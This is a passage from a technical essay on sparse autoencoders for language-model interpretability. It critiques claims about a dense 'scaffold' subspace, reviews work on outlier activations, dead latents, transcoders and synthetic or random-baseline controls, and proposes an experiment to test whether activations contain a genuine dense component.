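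Removing the scaffold also reduced the accuracy of classifying MMLU questions by topic from 98.7% to chance. Deng and colleagues conclude that the scaffold is semantically informative. This follows only if the classifier was retrained on the altered activations. A linear classifier gives each topic a score, w · x + b, and picks the highest. Subtracting one fixed vector m from every activation changes each topic's score by its own fixed amount, w · m. If m is large, the same topic can score highest every time and accuracy falls to chance, even though m contains no information about the topic. A retrained classifier would probably find some topic information in the other 2,280 dimensions, since questions about law and chemistry use different words.

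### Missing from the dictionary, or spread across it?

Ordinary sparse latents also encode much of what the dense branch captures. When Deng and colleagues switched off the 787 latents most aligned with the scaffold, cross-entropy rose by a factor of 2.9, well short of 7.5. Switching off 2,048 latents aligned with topics left topic classification almost unchanged. They conclude that sparse dictionaries encode the scaffold redundantly, across so many latents that removing hundreds doesn't remove it.

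If so, the SAE does represent the scaffold, though wastefully. Neuronpedia's figures support this for an ordinary Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12. Replacing the activation with that SAE's reconstruction raises the loss only from 2.94 to 3.05. If the reconstruction were missing a component whose removal multiplies the loss by even 2.8, the loss would be above 8. This SAE leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, but the scaffold can't be a large part of that quarter. Coding the scaffold may still use up some of the sparsity budget.

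The SAE's offset could also explain the results for single latents. The offset can store the average activation, and it stays in place when latents are switched off. Removing 787 latents and removing 24 principal components had almost the same effect, 2.9 and 2.8. If both left the average intact and removing the branch did not, that difference would explain all three numbers without any redundancy.

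### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

According to Deng and colleagues, the scaffold consists of the top principal components and outlier dimensions. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are far larger than those of most others. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces their discovery to a 2021 study of GPT-2 by Timkey and van Schijndel. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) describes how large OPT and BLOOM models later lost accuracy when run with 8-bit numbers unless these coordinates stayed at higher precision.

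A massive activation is an extreme value at one coordinate on one token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports values up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, they appeared at two coordinates, and only on the starting token and the first full stop or newline. Their size hardly depended on the text. They act as fixed bias terms that the model needs, and they concentrate attention on the few tokens where they occur.

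*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that massive activations start at a single layer and that the residual stream carries them forward. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the trigger to one coordinate in the input to one feedforward layer. When that coordinate is extreme enough, the layer's output is approximately a mixture of a few columns of its output matrix, and those columns already have the shape of a massive activation.

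Language models seem to need massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for their answers. The models rebuilt the same outlier at the starting token inside that channel, and pressure to make the channel sparse only strengthened the outlier.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that values this large can overflow the 16-bit format float16 in Gemma 3, since the format's maximum is about 65,500. Such values can also dominate a principal component analysis. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. In models with large values in the middle layers, one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers, while models without them needed hundreds.

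Suppose one token in 1,000 has a value of 8,000 at one coordinate, and the activations of the other 999 tokens each have a length of 100. The outlier adds 64 million to the total squared length, and the other tokens together add about 10 million. A rank-one branch that reproduces the outlier accounts for 86% of the total, even though it is irrelevant to the other 99.9% of tokens.

So a direction can be a top principal component without being dense. The outlier in this example is both sparse and rank one, which is the ambiguous case for robust PCA. A coordinate with the same large value on every token is dense, but it contains no information about the text, and a constant offset can represent it. A dense branch could absorb both kinds of outlier, and removing either could ruin the model's predictions. Repeating Deng and colleagues' tests with the outlier coordinates and the starting token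 left intact would show how much else the scaffold contains.

### Outliers and SAE training

Outliers also make SAEs harder to train, so a branch that absorbs them might help for that reason alone. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied latents that never fire, called dead latents. They split the value a latent computes before its threshold into two parts:

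w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

Here w holds the latent's encoder weights and μ is the average activation. The first part is the same on every token. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that coordinate starts at about +10 and fires on every token, while one with a weight of −0.01 starts at about −10 and never fires.

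Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For an untrained SAE with random weights, they derive the share of latents that never get above zero as

Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 tokens. In a TopK SAE, a latent must also rank among the k largest on at least one token. This changes the formula to approximately Φ(t − C/γ), where t is 2.42 for k = 64 and 8,192 latents.

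| γ | Never above zero | Never among the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |

Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents that never got above zero, and 0.89 with the share that never ranked in the top k.

Training can revive these latents, but those stuck below zero recover only as the SAE's offset approaches the average. After 2 million steps, the offset reached about 90% of the average at γ = 20, but only 50% to 70% at γ = 30 or more. Subtracting the average before training fixes this immediately. On AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, this subtraction reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

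The surviving latents also matched known concepts better. On the protein model ESM3, an SAE with 2,048 latents trained on centred activations captured 100 of 187 biological concepts, while one with 8,192 latents trained without centring captured 73. A better match can therefore come from preprocessing alone.

The problem is much milder in language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, and centring made little difference for GPT-2 and Pythia. The mechanism is still relevant to dense latents because it produces latents that fire on everything, as well as ones that never fire. An SAE might need some of the always-firing latents to reproduce the average until its offset matches that average.

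Centring wasn't enough to prevent dead latents in Evo1, a genomic model in which 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Latents that don't align with those components are rarely among the top k. PCA whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance along every component, eliminated the dead latents. A dense branch could have a similar effect by absorbing the strongest directions before they reach the sparse part. We would need to compare an SAE that has a dense branch with a plain SAE trained on centred and whitened activations to find out whether Deng and colleagues' gains require the branch.

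BatchTopK has its own sensitivity to large activations, which *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) describes. Suppose two tokens have the same content and share four latents, but the second token's activation is three times as long. The latents have values of 5, 4, 3 and 2 on the first token and 15, 12, 9 and 6 on the second. If BatchTopK keeps only the four largest values across both tokens, all four come from the second. If outliers cause the extra length, absorbing them in the dense branch first would divide the four places more evenly.

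### Are dense latents principal components?

Deng and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that most dense latents have little of their length in the top five principal components. The size of the branch could explain part of the difference. It has 24 dimensions, so a latent could lie mostly in components 6 to 24 and still be in the subspace that the branch absorbs.

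A latent can also depend heavily on a component that makes up little of its direction. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 100 along the first principal component and 1 along every other. If 5% of a latent's encoder length lies along the first component, that component contributes a standard deviation of 5 to the latent's reading, and all the others together contribute about 1. The first component then accounts for 96% of the reading's variance but only 0.25% of the encoder's squared length. If the dense branch absorbs that component, a dense latent could become sparse even though its encoder pointed almost entirely in other directions. The two findings are therefore compatible, but the 84% reduction doesn't show that the missing latents represented principal components.

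### Other designs with a part that isn't sparse

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, gave a transcoder a linear path from its input to its output. Their skip transcoder predicts a feedforward layer's output y from its input x:

ŷ = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

They compared it with a plain transcoder and an SAE trained on the layer's output, all on Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents and k = 32. "Fuzzing" here is an automated score for how well a written explanation predicts where a latent fires.

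| | Fuzzing score | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 74.6% | 1.10% |
| Transcoder | 85.4% | 1.23% |
| Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 0.73% |

Most of the gain in interpretability came from using a transcoder, while the skip path mainly helped preserve the model's performance. On Gemma 2 2B, loss increased by 0.53% with a skip transcoder and 1.60% with an SAE. We can't tell how much of that difference came from the skip path because the comparison didn't include a plain transcoder.

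The skip path hardly changed how often latents fired, in contrast to the 84% reduction from Deng and colleagues' branch. This makes sense because the path absorbs whatever is linear, whether it is dense or sparse. If a layer doubles a feature that appears on one token in 10,000, the skip path can reproduce this exactly, so a rare feature ends up in the part without a sparsity limit. The path also has no limit on its rank. That would make it useless in an SAE, where the input and the target are the same, but it is reasonable for a layer that computes something new. Transcoders are also convenient for tracing circuits because, as *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* explains, the direct connections between latents in two transcoders are linear when attention patterns are held fixed.

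*ReSAE* also removes a linear part, but it predicts each activation from an earlier layer's activation and trains the SAE on what is left. This is meant to stop SAEs at different layers from using latents to represent the same carried-forward information, which can be sparse or dense.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) instead splits activations into a part that could be predicted from earlier tokens and a part that is new at the current token. It argues that an ordinary SAE treats tokens as independent, whereas activations depend strongly on context. The previous 500 activations span a subspace that captures up to 80% of the variance in the next one. By comparison, 500 random directions in Gemma 2 2B would capture about 22% if the variance were spread evenly.

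The Temporal Feature Analyzer uses an attention step to build the predictable part of an activation from the codes of earlier tokens, with no limit on how many latents this part uses. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK step then encodes the remainder. When the model processed a story, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed between events, while the remainder's code resembled that of an ordinary SAE.

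The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but on its own explained only 11% to 17% of the variance. A large average activation could produce this difference. For example, if activations alternate between (10, 3) and (10, −3), a part that always equals (10, 0) makes up most of the length but explains none of the variance.

Adding the predictable part barely reduced the overall error. On web text, the Temporal Feature Analyzer explained 79% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. On stories it explained 73% and the SAE 72%, and on code both explained 75%. If the unexplained variance were mainly dense content that earlier tokens could predict, we would expect a larger improvement.

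Lubana and colleagues found that the attention patterns behind the predictable part were close to low-rank within each text, but the predictable part can still have a high rank across a whole dataset. Suppose each of 1,000 texts has its own topic vector, present on every token, and these vectors are equally strong and perpendicular. The predictable part then has rank one in each text but rank 1,000 overall, so a branch with 24 dimensions would capture only 2.4% of it. An ordinary SAE could represent each topic with one latent that fires on every token of its text but on only 0.1% of tokens in the dataset.

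*From Directions to Regions* (2026) allows for subspaces that vary in this way by dividing activation space into many regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation. This can describe data that are low-rank locally but not globally.

| Design | Content of the part that isn't sparse | When it can include a rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | The 24 directions that most help reconstruction | If the feature is very strong |
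| Paulo and colleagues | What is linear in the layer's input | If the layer treats it linearly |
| *ReSAE* | What an earlier layer predicts linearly | If it was already present there |
| Lubana and colleagues | What earlier tokens predict | If it persists through a text |

The training process can also affect the split. In Lubana and colleagues' experiments, the two parts competed to explain the same activations. On Llama, the sparse part often suddenly came to explain the activations, with the predictable part contributing nothing useful, until they replaced TopK with BatchTopK. They also found that the predictable part didn't dominate in a deeper layer of Llama, and suggest that the model discards context there that is no longer useful. The sudden shifts to the sparse part are harder to attribute to the model, since changing that part's activation function was enough to prevent them. Deng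 and colleagues' dictionary can represent the same content as their dense branch, so it would be useful to know whether the branch absorbs the same subspace in every training run.

### Robust PCA on activations

No published study appears to have run robust PCA itself on a language model's activations. *ICA Lens* (2026) applies another classical method, independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data vary independently. It reports that standard ICA is unreliable on residual streams, partly because some tokens have very large activations and partly because a few components converge slowly or oscillate.

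Robust PCA should handle massive activations better, because it puts isolated large values in the sparse part. Plain robust PCA wouldn't isolate ordinary features, but it could still help test the scaffold. Training Deng and colleagues' branch on activations with the massive values removed would show whether it still absorbs a similar subspace. A more direct test would use the version of robust PCA that takes a known dictionary, with the dictionary fixed to that of a trained SAE. In that version, the penalty determines the rank of the dense part, so it doesn't have to be set to 24 in advance.

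## Tests where the right answer is known

An SAE with a 24-dimensional dense branch returns a 24-dimensional dense part whatever data it receives. Researchers can test whether that part reflects real structure by applying the same method to data whose structure they know, such as synthetic activations made only of sparse features. They can also apply it to activations from untrained models, or to random data with the same covariance as real activations.

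### Synthetic activations made of sparse features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark in which every activation is a sum of known features. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present in each sample. Most of the features form trees, so that "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is. The only component that isn't sparse is a fixed offset of length 0.5, compared with an average activation length of 28.

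The data therefore contain no separate dense component, but a correct SAE would still have some dense latents. The features' firing rates follow a power law that starts at 40%, and about 15 features fire more often than the usual 10% threshold for density. Any dense latents beyond those would be artefacts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report reconstruction error and how well the SAEs recover the features, but not how many dense latents the SAEs learned.

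The SAEs had 4,096 latents each, deliberately fewer than the number of features. The test measured how well each latent's firing predicted the presence of its closest feature. The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, which learns from labelled examples, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain the information that the SAEs fail to recover.

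Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their own SAEs on the same benchmark. "Match" in this table is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent. Unrelated directions would score between 0.1 and 0.15.

| SAE | Unexplained variance, k = 20 | Match, k = 20 | Unexplained variance, k = 100 | Match, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
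| TopK | 10% | 0.64 | 5% | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 16% | 0.44 | 11% | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 20% | 0.32 | 11% | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 23% | 0.31 | 16% | 0.38 |

Even with three times as many active latents as there are features in a typical sample, these SAEs leave 5% to 16% of the variance unexplained. At k = 20, the Matryoshka SAE leaves almost a quarter unexplained, close to the quarter that the Gemma Scope SAE misses, so an error of that size is not evidence of a dense component. Matryoshka SAEs ranked first in one study and last in the other, but the studies measured recovery differently. Training settings may matter as much as the SAE's design.

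Korznikov and colleagues also made simpler data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so neither the number of latents nor the number active at once was too small. When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance. When firing rates ranged from 0.0003% to 6%, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones.

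These data are far more crowded than a language model's activations are likely to be. If 20 features of strength 1 point in random directions in 100 dimensions, projecting onto an absent feature's direction gives a reading with a standard deviation of about 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features would then give readings above 1, twice the number of features present. With 80 features in 2,304 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.19, and practically no absent feature would give a reading above 1. Although the failure is real, its size probably doesn't carry over to Gemma 2 2B.

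Sparse features can also produce a dense subspace. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) builds each feature's direction by mixing an independent direction with one that all features share, and activates exactly 16 features per sample. If each active feature has strength 1 and a component of 0.3 along the shared direction, every sample has a component of 4.8 along that direction, which accounts for about 61% of the sample's squared length. A dense branch would easily absorb this component, but an SAE with the correct dictionary would reconstruct it without one.

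Lower error doesn't show that a method has found the right structure either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. As the researchers packed the true features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the features less well. Their extra flexibility let them fit accidental overlaps between features. A dense branch also adds flexibility, so it could reduce error in the same way.

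Deng and colleagues' branch also improved scores on sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses SynthSAEBench to check whether those two scores track how well an SAE recovers the true features. Adding a branch to SAEs trained on the benchmark would show whether the scores also improve when there is no dense component to capture.

### Untrained models

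A language model with random weights hasn't learned to represent position in a sentence or confidence in its next prediction. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared trained models with models at initialisation and with models whose weights they had replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, in one version keeping the trained token embeddings. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each embedding, so the same word had a different vector every time.

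Automated interpretability scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones, and close to chance for the control. Explained variance was also much closer between trained and random models, and often far lower for the control. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a model's activations about as well as a trained model's even if the model has learned nothing.

Latents in random models tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract features. A random model still gives each token a consistent vector, so an SAE can do well by learning one latent per token.

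Heap and colleagues measured reconstruction error but did not report the number of dense latents. A count would help because latents for single tokens should rarely be dense, since even "the" makes up only about 5% of English text. If SAEs trained on models with random weights learned as many dense latents as SAEs trained on trained models, the cause would have to be the architecture, the text or the SAE. If they learned almost none, the dense latents in trained models would more likely reflect something the models had learned.

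Random networks may also make data look sparser. Heap and colleagues passed two kinds of artificial data through a small random network, one made of sparse features and the other Gaussian. SAEs trained on the original data needed much less activity to reconstruct the sparse data than the Gaussian data to the same accuracy. The difference was much smaller for the network's outputs. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may produce fairly sparse outputs whatever the input. However, a random network stretches some directions more than others, which makes data easier to reconstruct even if they aren't sparse.

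The contrast between trained and randomly initialised models is clearer in individual coordinates. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in the raw coordinates of three recent models, without using SAEs. When the models were randomly initialised, none of the 175 candidate features reached the detection threshold in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and only 11 did in Mistral 7B. So training does add structure, even though common SAE scores often don't reflect it.

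### Random dictionaries on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues also kept the real activations and randomised parts of the SAE. These are their results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 and 73,728 latents, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. "Causal editing" measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
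|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Trained, but kept close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random, drawn from the activations' covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random, all directions equally likely | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The second row is less random than it looks, because its latents could still learn a great deal. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but this allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to the start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

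The last two rows are more relevant to dense structure. Drawing directions from the covariance makes the dictionary favour directions in which activations vary most. This alone closes a third of the gap in explained variance between uniformly random directions and a trained dictionary. The rest of the gap could come from sparse features, but training an SAE on purely Gaussian data might also improve its dictionary.

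Random dictionaries do worse on some other tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE latents to match corresponding items, giving more weight to rare latents. A random dictionary with the same weighting did not reproduce the trained SAE's performance, and on two collections of formal mathematics no control came close to it. The comparison also shows that sparsity is hard to match. The random code averaged about 123 active latents and the SAE about 128, but the random code's median was only 50.

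### Gaussian data with the same covariance

To separate covariance from sparse structure, we can generate artificial activations

x̃ = μ + Σ^(1/2) z

where μ is the average of the real activations, Σ is their covariance matrix and z is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers. The result has the same principal components as the real data, with the same variance along each. PCA would therefore leave the same error on both datasets at any rank.

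The Gaussian version loses any sparse structure. Suppose a feature has strength 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere. A latent that fires on that 1% reconstructs it perfectly. In the Gaussian version, the same direction has a standard deviation of about 1 on every token, and a latent that fires on the highest 1% of values captures only 7% of the variance. If an SAE does much better on real activations than on their Gaussian version at the same L0, the activations have structure beyond their covariance that an SAE can use.

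*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* generated points this way from the covariance of 32,000 activations, but used them to test how sensitive the model is to changes. In experiments with small random networks, Heap and colleagues matched the data's mean and standard deviation but not its full covariance. No published study appears to have trained SAEs on Gaussian data with the full covariance of a language model's activations.

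Massive activations would spoil this control. In the earlier example, one token in 1,000 had a value of 8,000 at one coordinate. The Gaussian version would instead vary at that coordinate on every token, with a standard deviation of about 253, so it would contain a dense component that the real data lack. The problem can be severe in practice. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a standard GPT-2 SAE leaves only 0.7% of the total variance unexplained, but 15% of the variance in what the paper calls content. Content therefore makes up less than 5% of the total variance, and a Gaussian version would mostly reproduce variance that isn't content.

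Similar errors on real and Gaussian data wouldn't prove that the real data lack sparse structure, because the autoencoder might be unable to use it. *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (2024) proves that a simple autoencoder with a linear decoder, trained by gradient descent, ends up with the same error on Gaussian data with random entries set to zero as on ordinary Gaussian data. That autoencoder compresses its input, unlike an SAE, but an SAE might also fail to use sparse structure.

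### A proposed experiment

The following proposed experiment would combine these controls to test for a dense subspace. No published study appears to have carried it out.

1. Collect activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where Deng and colleagues tested their branch. Leave out the starting token and any token with a massive activation, subtract the average, and keep some documents aside for testing.
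2. Generate Gaussian data with the same covariance, and sparse-only data in which no feature is present on more than 10% of samples. Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* site offers tools for building custom data of the second kind.
3. On each of the three datasets, train SAEs with 16,384 latents and dense branches of rank 0, 8, 24 and 64. Five seeds for each combination would make 60 training runs.
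4. Adjust each SAE's L0 so that all of them use the same total number of bits per token.
5. Compare their error on held-out data, the agreement between seeds, and the effect of removing the branch's subspace from the model.

Testing several ranks is necessary because the rank limits what can count as dense. Equal description length prevents a branch from winning just because it has more numbers to work with. Suppose every value takes 8 bits, on top of the 9 or so needed to identify each active latent. An SAE with no branch and an L0 of 80 then uses about 1,365 bits per token. The other SAEs would need these settings:

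| Rank of branch | Bits for the branch | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 8 | 64 | 76 |
| 24 | 192 | 68 |
| 64 | 512 | 48 |

A real run should calculate the bits more carefully. If a latent fires half the time, recording whether it fired takes at most 1 bit per token, but the simple count assigns 4.5 bits on average. That would unfairly penalise an ordinary SAE with dense latents. Values that vary more also need more bits for the same precision, so a coordinate with a standard deviation of 100 needs almost 7 bits more than one with a standard deviation of 1.

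We would measure agreement between seeds by comparing the subspaces that the branches write to. Two random 24-dimensional subspaces overlap by about 1% in this model, but the overlap between seeds should be far higher even on Gaussian data, because the branch will tend to learn the strongest principal components. The earlier finding that dense latents span a consistent subspace therefore needs to be compared with this Gaussian baseline. The informative cases are directions with similar variance. If one is active on every token and another only rarely, a branch trained on real data should consistently capture the first and leave the second to the dictionary. In the Gaussian version, the two directions differ only slightly in variance.

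For the causal test, we would replace the activation's component in the branch's subspace with its average and measure how much the model's loss rises. The Gaussian data use the same coordinates as the real activations, so we can do the same in the real model with the subspace learned from Gaussian data. Both replacements should remove equal variance. If they raise the loss by similar amounts, the amount of variance removed is enough to explain the effect. The sparse-only data have no corresponding language model, so there we would compare the branch with the known features instead.

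The three explanations of the shortfall predict different results:

| | Real dense subspace | Artefact of fitting | Unlearned or curved features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at equal description length | A branch reduces it on real data, but not on sparse-only data | A branch reduces it on both | A branch hardly reduces it on real data, but a wider dictionary does |
| Agreement between seeds | Higher than on Gaussian data | Similar to Gaussian data | Similar to Gaussian data |
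| Damage from removing the subspace | More than for the Gaussian subspace | Similar to the Gaussian subspace | Similar or less |

If the plain SAE does badly only because its L0 is too low, the branch's advantage should shrink at a larger budget, so the experiment should include a budget equivalent to an L0 of about 200. It should also add a known 24-dimensional dense component to the sparse-only data, to test whether it can detect dense structure at all. The error should then fall as the branch's rank increases to 24 and be higher at rank 64, where the extra dimensions use up bits without capturing anything dense.

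Some results would remain ambiguous. If every token had a component somewhere on a circle, a dense branch of rank 2 could represent it, and "dense" and "curved" would both describe it correctly. Sparse features that share a direction could also make a dense branch useful if the SAE had learned their directions badly. Running the experiment on a second sparse-only dataset with such a shared direction would show how large that effect can be.

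A dense remainder needs a separate test, because a branch of rank 64 would capture less than 3% of noise spread evenly over 2,304 dimensions. We could train one new SAE on the reconstruction errors of the SAE without a branch, and another on Gaussian data with the same covariance. Both should leave the same share of variance unexplained if the errors are Gaussian noise, but the SAE trained on the real errors should do better if they contain unlearned features. Engels and colleagues had no Gaussian comparison, so it's hard to say whether their SAEs left a high or low share unexplained (54% for the linear error and 59% for the nonlinear error). A better result on the real errors would rule out pure Gaussian noise, but it wouldn't prove that features are missing, since thresholds also leave errors that aren't Gaussian.
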